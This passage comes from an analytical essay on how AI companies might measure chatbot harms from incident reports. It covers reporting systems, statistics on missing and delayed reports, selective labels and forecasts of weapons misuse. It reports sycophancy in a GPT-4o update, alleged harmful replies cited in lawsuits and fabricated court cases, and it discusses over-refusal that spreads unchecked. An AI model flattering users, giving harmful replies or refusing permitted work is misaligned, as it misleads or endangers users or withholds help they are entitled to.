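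The same approach failed on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined NASA's similar system for rail workers, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI would have similar trouble because AI companies compete fiercely and guard information about their models. The companies also have almost no labour unions, which help run another of aviation's voluntary programmes.

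The effect of data breach laws is a good argument for making some reporting mandatory. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% when states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Companies may have become more careful because they could no longer hide a breach.

But mandatory systems usually cover only severe harm, and most incidents are not severe. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If a patient checks a chatbot's advice with a pharmacist and learns that following it would have been dangerous, that near miss is worth reporting, but no company is likely to know about it. Dixon and Frase therefore recommend combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports from professionals and the public.

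The combination has a further advantage for chatbots, because doctors see the injury and companies have the record of the conversation. A doctor could report a suspected case and, with the patient's consent, include a code identifying the conversation. The company would then have to supply the model version and the relevant replies.

High reporting rates are possible when many people can contribute. Wei and Heim mention a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, through one main system and at least ten others. A wildlife collision is easier to recognise than bad advice from a chatbot, so the reporting rate for chatbot harms is unlikely to reach 91%, but it might be higher than the 6% in the median drug study.

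Fear of lawsuits would keep some people from reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. AI companies have the same worry, and dozens of families are already suing OpenAI. Complete secrecy would be unfair to those families, but a law could protect the report and still let a court obtain the original conversation.

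The wording of the condition that triggers a mandatory report also matters, because companies look for ways around it. Some states did not require companies to report a breach if the stolen data was encrypted. According to Kesari, companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. An AI company could similarly evade a rule that applies only when it believes its model contributed to a death. A rule that applied whenever a doctor, a relative or someone in a court filing alleged that the model had contributed would be harder to avoid, and the report could include a separate field for the company to disagree.

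## What the cases share: rarity, missing reports and delay in numbers

An AI company that suspects a type of reply is harmful usually has only a few cases to go on, whereas a drug regulator that suspects a side effect can ask for a controlled study. The table compares the main cases by who noticed the harm, how long the evidence took, what connected the harm to an output and what the evidence corrected.

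| Case | Who noticed | Lag | Linkage | What it corrected | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users | About three days | Screenshots | Category: sycophancy became a release test | Missed harm |
| Shopping experiment | Simulated and paid customers | Minutes | Built into the experiment | Labels: the ratings used in training | Missed harm |
| Tumbler Ridge | Police | Eight months | A name in the news that matched an account | Referral threshold, at least in part | Missed danger from a user |
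| Adam Raine | His parents | Up to nine months | Chats on his devices | No known label | Missed harm (alleged) |
| Bromide poisoning | Hospital doctors | Three months | None, for lack of a chat log | Nothing | Unknown |
| Bowen Wan | Her parents | About nine months | Chats in her account | Nothing so far | Missed harm (alleged) |
| Influence campaigns | OpenAI and outside researchers | Up to 15 months | Matching text in public posts | Ratings of reach | Harm often overstated |
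| *Mata v. Avianca* | Opposing lawyers | Two weeks | A public court filing | Category: developers can test for invented cases | Missed harm |
| Incidents involving children | Mostly journalists, litigants and regulators | Days to years | Often no output on record | Categories: harm to people who never used the system | Mostly missed harm |

Outside the experiment, these outcomes led to corrections in categories and thresholds, but hardly ever in the label on a particular reply. Most revealed missed harms, and none showed that a reply a company had refused to give would have been safe. Journalists and lawyers look for injuries, which explains part of this pattern, but missing reports would produce much the same pattern even without that. The inputs to the calculations below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values for chatbots.

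### One report against a year of silence

Suppose that a company sees a 1% chance that a certain type of reply is harmful. If it is harmful, there is a 5% chance that someone reports the harm within a year. If it is harmless, there is still a 0.01% chance of a mistaken report, perhaps from a family that blames the chatbot for a death it had nothing to do with. Bayes' theorem gives the company's new estimate in each case:

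P(harmful, given no report) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.95%

P(harmful, given a report) = (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 83%

A year without reports lowers the estimate only from 1% to 0.95%, because the company would expect no reports whether or not the replies were harmful. A report would change the estimate much more, because a harmful type of reply is 500 times as likely to produce one as a harmless type. Outcomes can therefore overturn an "acceptable" label far more easily than they can confirm it. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm among four basic problems with raw incident counts.

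A single report is strong evidence only if mistaken reports are very rare. If a harmless type of reply had a 1% chance of attracting a mistaken report, as it might after heavy publicity, a report would raise the estimate to only about 5%. Chat logs help because they let a company discard reports that blame the wrong product or misquote the reply. Better reporting would make the absence of reports more informative. If people reported half of all harms instead of 5%, a year without reports would cut the estimate to 0.5%.

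### What a million quiet outputs can show

An absence of reports is more informative when there have been many chances for a report. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons how to measure this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming that nobody had died in their series of operations. If an event has not happened in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can therefore say only that the risk of death is probably below 1%.

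The 3 in this "rule of three" comes from a short calculation. If each operation carries a risk p, the chance of n operations without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the risk were any higher, a run this quiet would happen less than 5% of the time.

For a chatbot that has given a million replies of some type, the bound would be 3 in a million if every injury came to light. With 5% reporting, the company sees only one injury in 20, so the bound is 20 times as high:

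3 / (0.05 × 1,000,000) = 6 in 100,000.

Those million replies could have hurt up to 60 people, and the lack of reports would still not be surprising. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures at scale by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. By that method, a billion such replies could cause as many as 60,000 injuries. This is the highest number the company can't rule out, not an estimate, and the true number might be zero.

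The bound depends on the reporting rate, so a company that does not know its rate cannot calculate one. If people report one injury in 1,000, a million replies with no reported injuries are consistent with 3,000 actual injuries.

The rule also assumes independent trials, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes. A flaw in one model can violate that assumption by hurting many similar users at once. A million replies about medication may also include only 100 to people with severe epilepsy. For those people the bound is about 60%, which is too high to be useful, and the other 999,900 replies do not lower it.

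In other situations the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. A company might divide a million replies into ten types of 100,000 each. If every injury came to light, each type's bound would allow three injuries, or 30 in total, while the bound for all the replies together would allow only three. A company could reduce both problems by starting from what it already knows, such as the danger of stopping a particular drug. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* develops this approach, but using it for harm labels means relying more on the expert judgment that the outcomes were supposed to check.

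### Ninety attackers and 100,000 false alarms

With violence, a company has to act on its prediction before there is any outcome. Imagine a billion users, of whom 100 will carry out a serious attack. A classifier flags 90% of the future attackers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. That is far better than any system is likely to manage, but it produces

100 × 0.9 = 90 true flags, and

999,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000 false ones.

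Only about one flag in 1,100 correctly identifies an attacker. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 11 million for half the flags to be correct.

Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers kept 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, they would refer 81 future attackers and 1,000 other people to the police, or about one attacker in every 13 referrals. Mass shootings do so much damage that this might well justify the police time, but 1,000 people who were not going to commit one would come under suspicion. Some of those referrals could still be useful, because the people concerned might commit lesser violence or need urgent help.

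Almost every flag is false, so the company can estimate its false-alarm rate by dividing flags by users, without following anyone up. Outcomes would help it estimate its detection rate, which requires known attackers, but it will probably know of very few, including the one at Tumbler Ridge. If it had flagged nine of the ten attackers it knew about, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%.

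### Waiting for late reports

Even the harms that people do report take time to reach the company. Suppose that the lag follows an exponential distribution with an average of eight months, roughly the time between Bowen Wan's death and her parents' lawsuit. The share of eventual reports that have arrived after t months is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/8).

The figure is 31% after three months, 78% after a year and 95% after two years, by which time the evidence concerns an old product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the cycle of developing AI agents, deploying them and learning from their use at about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but the paper, whose contributors include several insurers, argues that loss records will lag behind AI agents and recommends performance tests as a substitute.

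A company in a hurry might treat every reply without a report as harmless and train a model on those labels. If 1,000 replies have hurt someone and 5% of the injuries eventually lead to a report, about 16 of the 50 reports will arrive in the first three months. A model trained at that point would learn to treat the other 984 or so harmful replies as harmless. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites research showing that uneven medical testing can systematically bias training labels. Reporting bias would do the same here, because replies that cause harms people are ashamed to report would be labeled harmless.

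The simplest remedy is to wait. Online advertisers have the same difficulty, because a customer may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) divides the waiting time into shorter windows and records "no purchase" for a window only after it has ended. Waiting makes the labels more complete but leaves fewer recent examples to learn from. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proves that a moderate wait can work better than labeling immediately when the period for collecting data is fixed. However, Gaikwad finds that the missing labels can mislead a model when one label is much more common than the other, as "harmless" is for chatbot replies.

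Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) offers a way to learn without waiting so long. It adds a second model that predicts the delay, and uses it to decide whether a missing purchase means "no" or "too early to tell". For chatbots, let p be the chance that a reply will eventually lead to a report. If t months have passed in silence, the chance that a report is still coming is

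p·e^(−t/8) / (1 − p + p·e^(−t/8)).

With p at 20%, the chance is still about 15% after three months, so the company should not yet treat the reply as harmless. After two years it is about 1%. In practice nobody knows p or the average delay beforehand. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) describes how to estimate both from the data. The method starts with rough guesses and uses them to calculate the chance that each case without a report will still turn positive. It then refits the models of p and the delay with those chances as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

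The exponential curve is a convenient assumption, but real delays often don't follow it. Yoshikawa and Imai predicted real purchases better by letting the data determine the shape of the delay. In *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) add that real delays have long tails, differ between advertisers and change over time. Delays in reports of harm would probably change more abruptly, because one well-publicised lawsuit can bring in years of old cases within a month.

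The more serious problem is that the method assumes every outcome eventually appears in the data. That is reasonable for a shop that records its own sales, but of the 984 harmful replies that looked safe after three months, only 34 would be reported later and the other 950 never would be. Even a perfect correction for delay would recover only those 34. The model would still estimate how likely a reply is to be reported, which is the chance of harm multiplied by the reporting rate, and the reports alone are not enough to separate the two. A company would need a survey or active follow-up to find the reporting rate, and correcting for delay would be of little use without it.

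### Learning about replies that nobody received

Over-refusal leaves hardly any trace because a reply that is never given has no outcome. It can also grow. When a reply hurts someone, the company has a reason to start refusing replies of that type, and once it does, there are no new outcomes from those replies that could give it a reason to stop.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a loop of this kind, in which a decision-maker publishes a model, sees outcomes only for the cases the model accepts, and retrains on those cases. In one simple example, all the accepted cases have the same outcome, and retraining on them alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed. Lenders' credit algorithms have a similar problem. According to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, testing them on approved applicants misrepresents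 how accurate and fair they are for everyone who applies.

Statisticians can try to extrapolate from the outcomes they have to the ones they lack. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) does this for loans, but shows that the data cannot determine the missing outcomes without further assumptions. Extrapolation also requires similar cases that received different decisions. If a chatbot refuses every question about combining two particular drugs, there are no answered cases to extrapolate from.

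De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the data include everything relevant. They suggest filling in some of those outcomes where experts consistently agree. Applying this to refused replies would mean trusting the harm label again.

Better evidence requires answering some requests that the company now refuses. A company could do this by varying its threshold at random. If it refuses requests that a classifier scores above 0.8, it could answer a random 1% of those between 0.8 and 0.85 and see what happens. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) relates selective labels to bandit problems, in which a decision-maker sees only the result of the option it chose, and so may sometimes choose an option to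 learn about it.

Missing reports make this kind of learning harder to justify ethically. By the rule of three, an absence of reports can rule out a given risk only if that risk would have produced about three reports. If only 5% of injuries are reported, three reports correspond to 60 injuries, so the test would have to be large enough to hurt about 60 people if the replies really carried that risk. If researchers instead contacted every participant afterwards and learned of every injury, the number would fall to three. Nobody should run such a test without following up with participants.

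With consent and follow-up, a randomized test seems acceptable for mild harms, such as an upset stomach after bad cooking advice. Testing replies about suicide methods this way would be wrong. A user also cannot consent on behalf of other people they might hurt. But refusals can also cause harm, since someone who cannot find out whether two drugs are safe together may guess.

Natural experiments avoid exposing anyone for the sake of research. When OpenAI reduced needless refusals in GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, researchers with access to linked medical records could have compared users' hospital visits before and after the change. The comparison would have been rough because the new model also differed in other ways.

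A fixed threshold allows a better comparison. A user whose request scores 0.79 gets an answer and a user whose request scores 0.81 does not, though the two requests are probably much alike. Users in either group may later go to hospital, so a difference in how often they do would show the average effect of answering requests near the threshold. It would not show the effect of answering a request that scores 0.99.

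A cautious company can also study what happened after a more permissive chatbot answered requests that its own chatbot refuses. This adds no risk beyond what the other company's users have already taken, but that company would have to share its data. Even if the two products attract different users, comparing them could show whether refusals have any effect, since users refused by one chatbot may ask another.

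Until such studies exist, companies could state more clearly which of their error rates are based on outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* evaluates patients with known outcomes separately from those with only expert guesses. A company could similarly publish separate error rates for delivered and refused replies, instead of combining evidence and guesses in a single figure.

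### Harms too grave to wait for

For a biological or chemical weapon that could kill thousands of people, no experiment of this kind is permissible, and the first clear proof that a label was wrong might be the attack itself. Silence is also very weak evidence. Suppose that four years pass without an attack in which a chatbot helped. Four is too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53% a year.

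Even if the annual risk were 53%, there would be a 5% chance of four quiet years. Almost everyone thinks the risk is lower than that, but they need evidence other than the quiet years to support that view. The models used in those years were also weaker than the ones people will use next.

Developers can at least estimate how often a model will give dangerous instructions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. They call the chance that a request succeeds its elicitation probability. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

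1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A small test would probably find none. The researchers therefore estimate how likely each request in a small test is to produce a harmful output, fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

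They tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from 2024. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of these misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it still leaves a large margin of error. The method also predicts outputs rather than attacks, so someone still has to label harm by deciding which instructions would really help an attacker.

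*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if each of four steps has a 1% chance given the step before, the chance of all four is one in 100 million. The models had at most four layers, and the event was only the choice of a particular next token, so this is a long way from forecasting help with weapons. The paper also found that a method that tended to overestimate rare events could beat a less biased one if the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. This finding is easier to apply to weapons, where a missed danger is much worse than a needless refusal, so a developer should probably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the risk.

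Near misses provide evidence closer to real attacks. For example, a man might get workable instructions from a chatbot and start buying equipment, and the police might catch him only because a neighbour complained about the smell. The company should correct its label for the chatbot's response even though nobody was hurt, because, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, a good outcome is not the same as a good decision.

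Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers pool data on near misses as well as incidents. They cite the nuclear industry, where operators began inspecting each other's plants and pooling incident data after the Three Mile Island accident, and serious incidents then declined sharply. The precedent is encouraging, though other safety improvements probably contributed to the decline. It may also transfer poorly to AI, because engineers understand fairly well how a stuck valve can lead to a meltdown, but nobody knows how many people with dangerous instructions would go on to build a weapon.

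Experts can forecast harms that have never happened. Where no data exist, Mengesha and colleagues ask experts for a plausible range, and give no estimate if the range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Many forecasts about weapons might have ranges wider than that. It is also hard to tell from outcomes which expert is right. If one expert puts the annual chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, their forecasts imply a 99.0% and a 99.9% chance of ten years without an attack, so ten such years would be little evidence for either forecast. Researchers could score the experts on events that happen more often, such as arrests for attempted weapons-making, but experts who predict arrests well may not predict attacks well.

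The main objection to relying on these substitutes is that labels drift when nobody checks them against events. A policy team that fears a catastrophe has strong reasons to forbid more topics and few to allow any again, so a vaccine researcher may eventually get the same refusals as an attacker. The labels can also become more lenient if the team hears of no incidents for years and decides its rules are excessive.

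A label can also go out of date when the world changes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in learning which of about 590,000 transactions were fraudulent. Monitoring that didn't use outcomes caught every simulated change in the kinds of transaction, but missed changes in which transactions were fraudulent when the transactions looked the same as before. A chatbot company would likewise notice a surge of questions about a chemical, but not that an old answer had become more dangerous because a once-scarce ingredient was now easy to buy.

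The risk of drift is a good reason to check weapons labels, but not to wait for outcomes before applying them. A company can ask outside experts to relabel old replies without seeing the current labels. Researchers can test whether novices can follow a chatbot's instructions using harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials. Neither check measures how many attacks the policy prevents, but both could reveal that a label is no longer accurate. To find false alarms, the company could let scientists appeal refusals. It would have to verify their identities, since an attacker might also appeal, but appeals would provide evidence of needless refusals without anyone being hurt.
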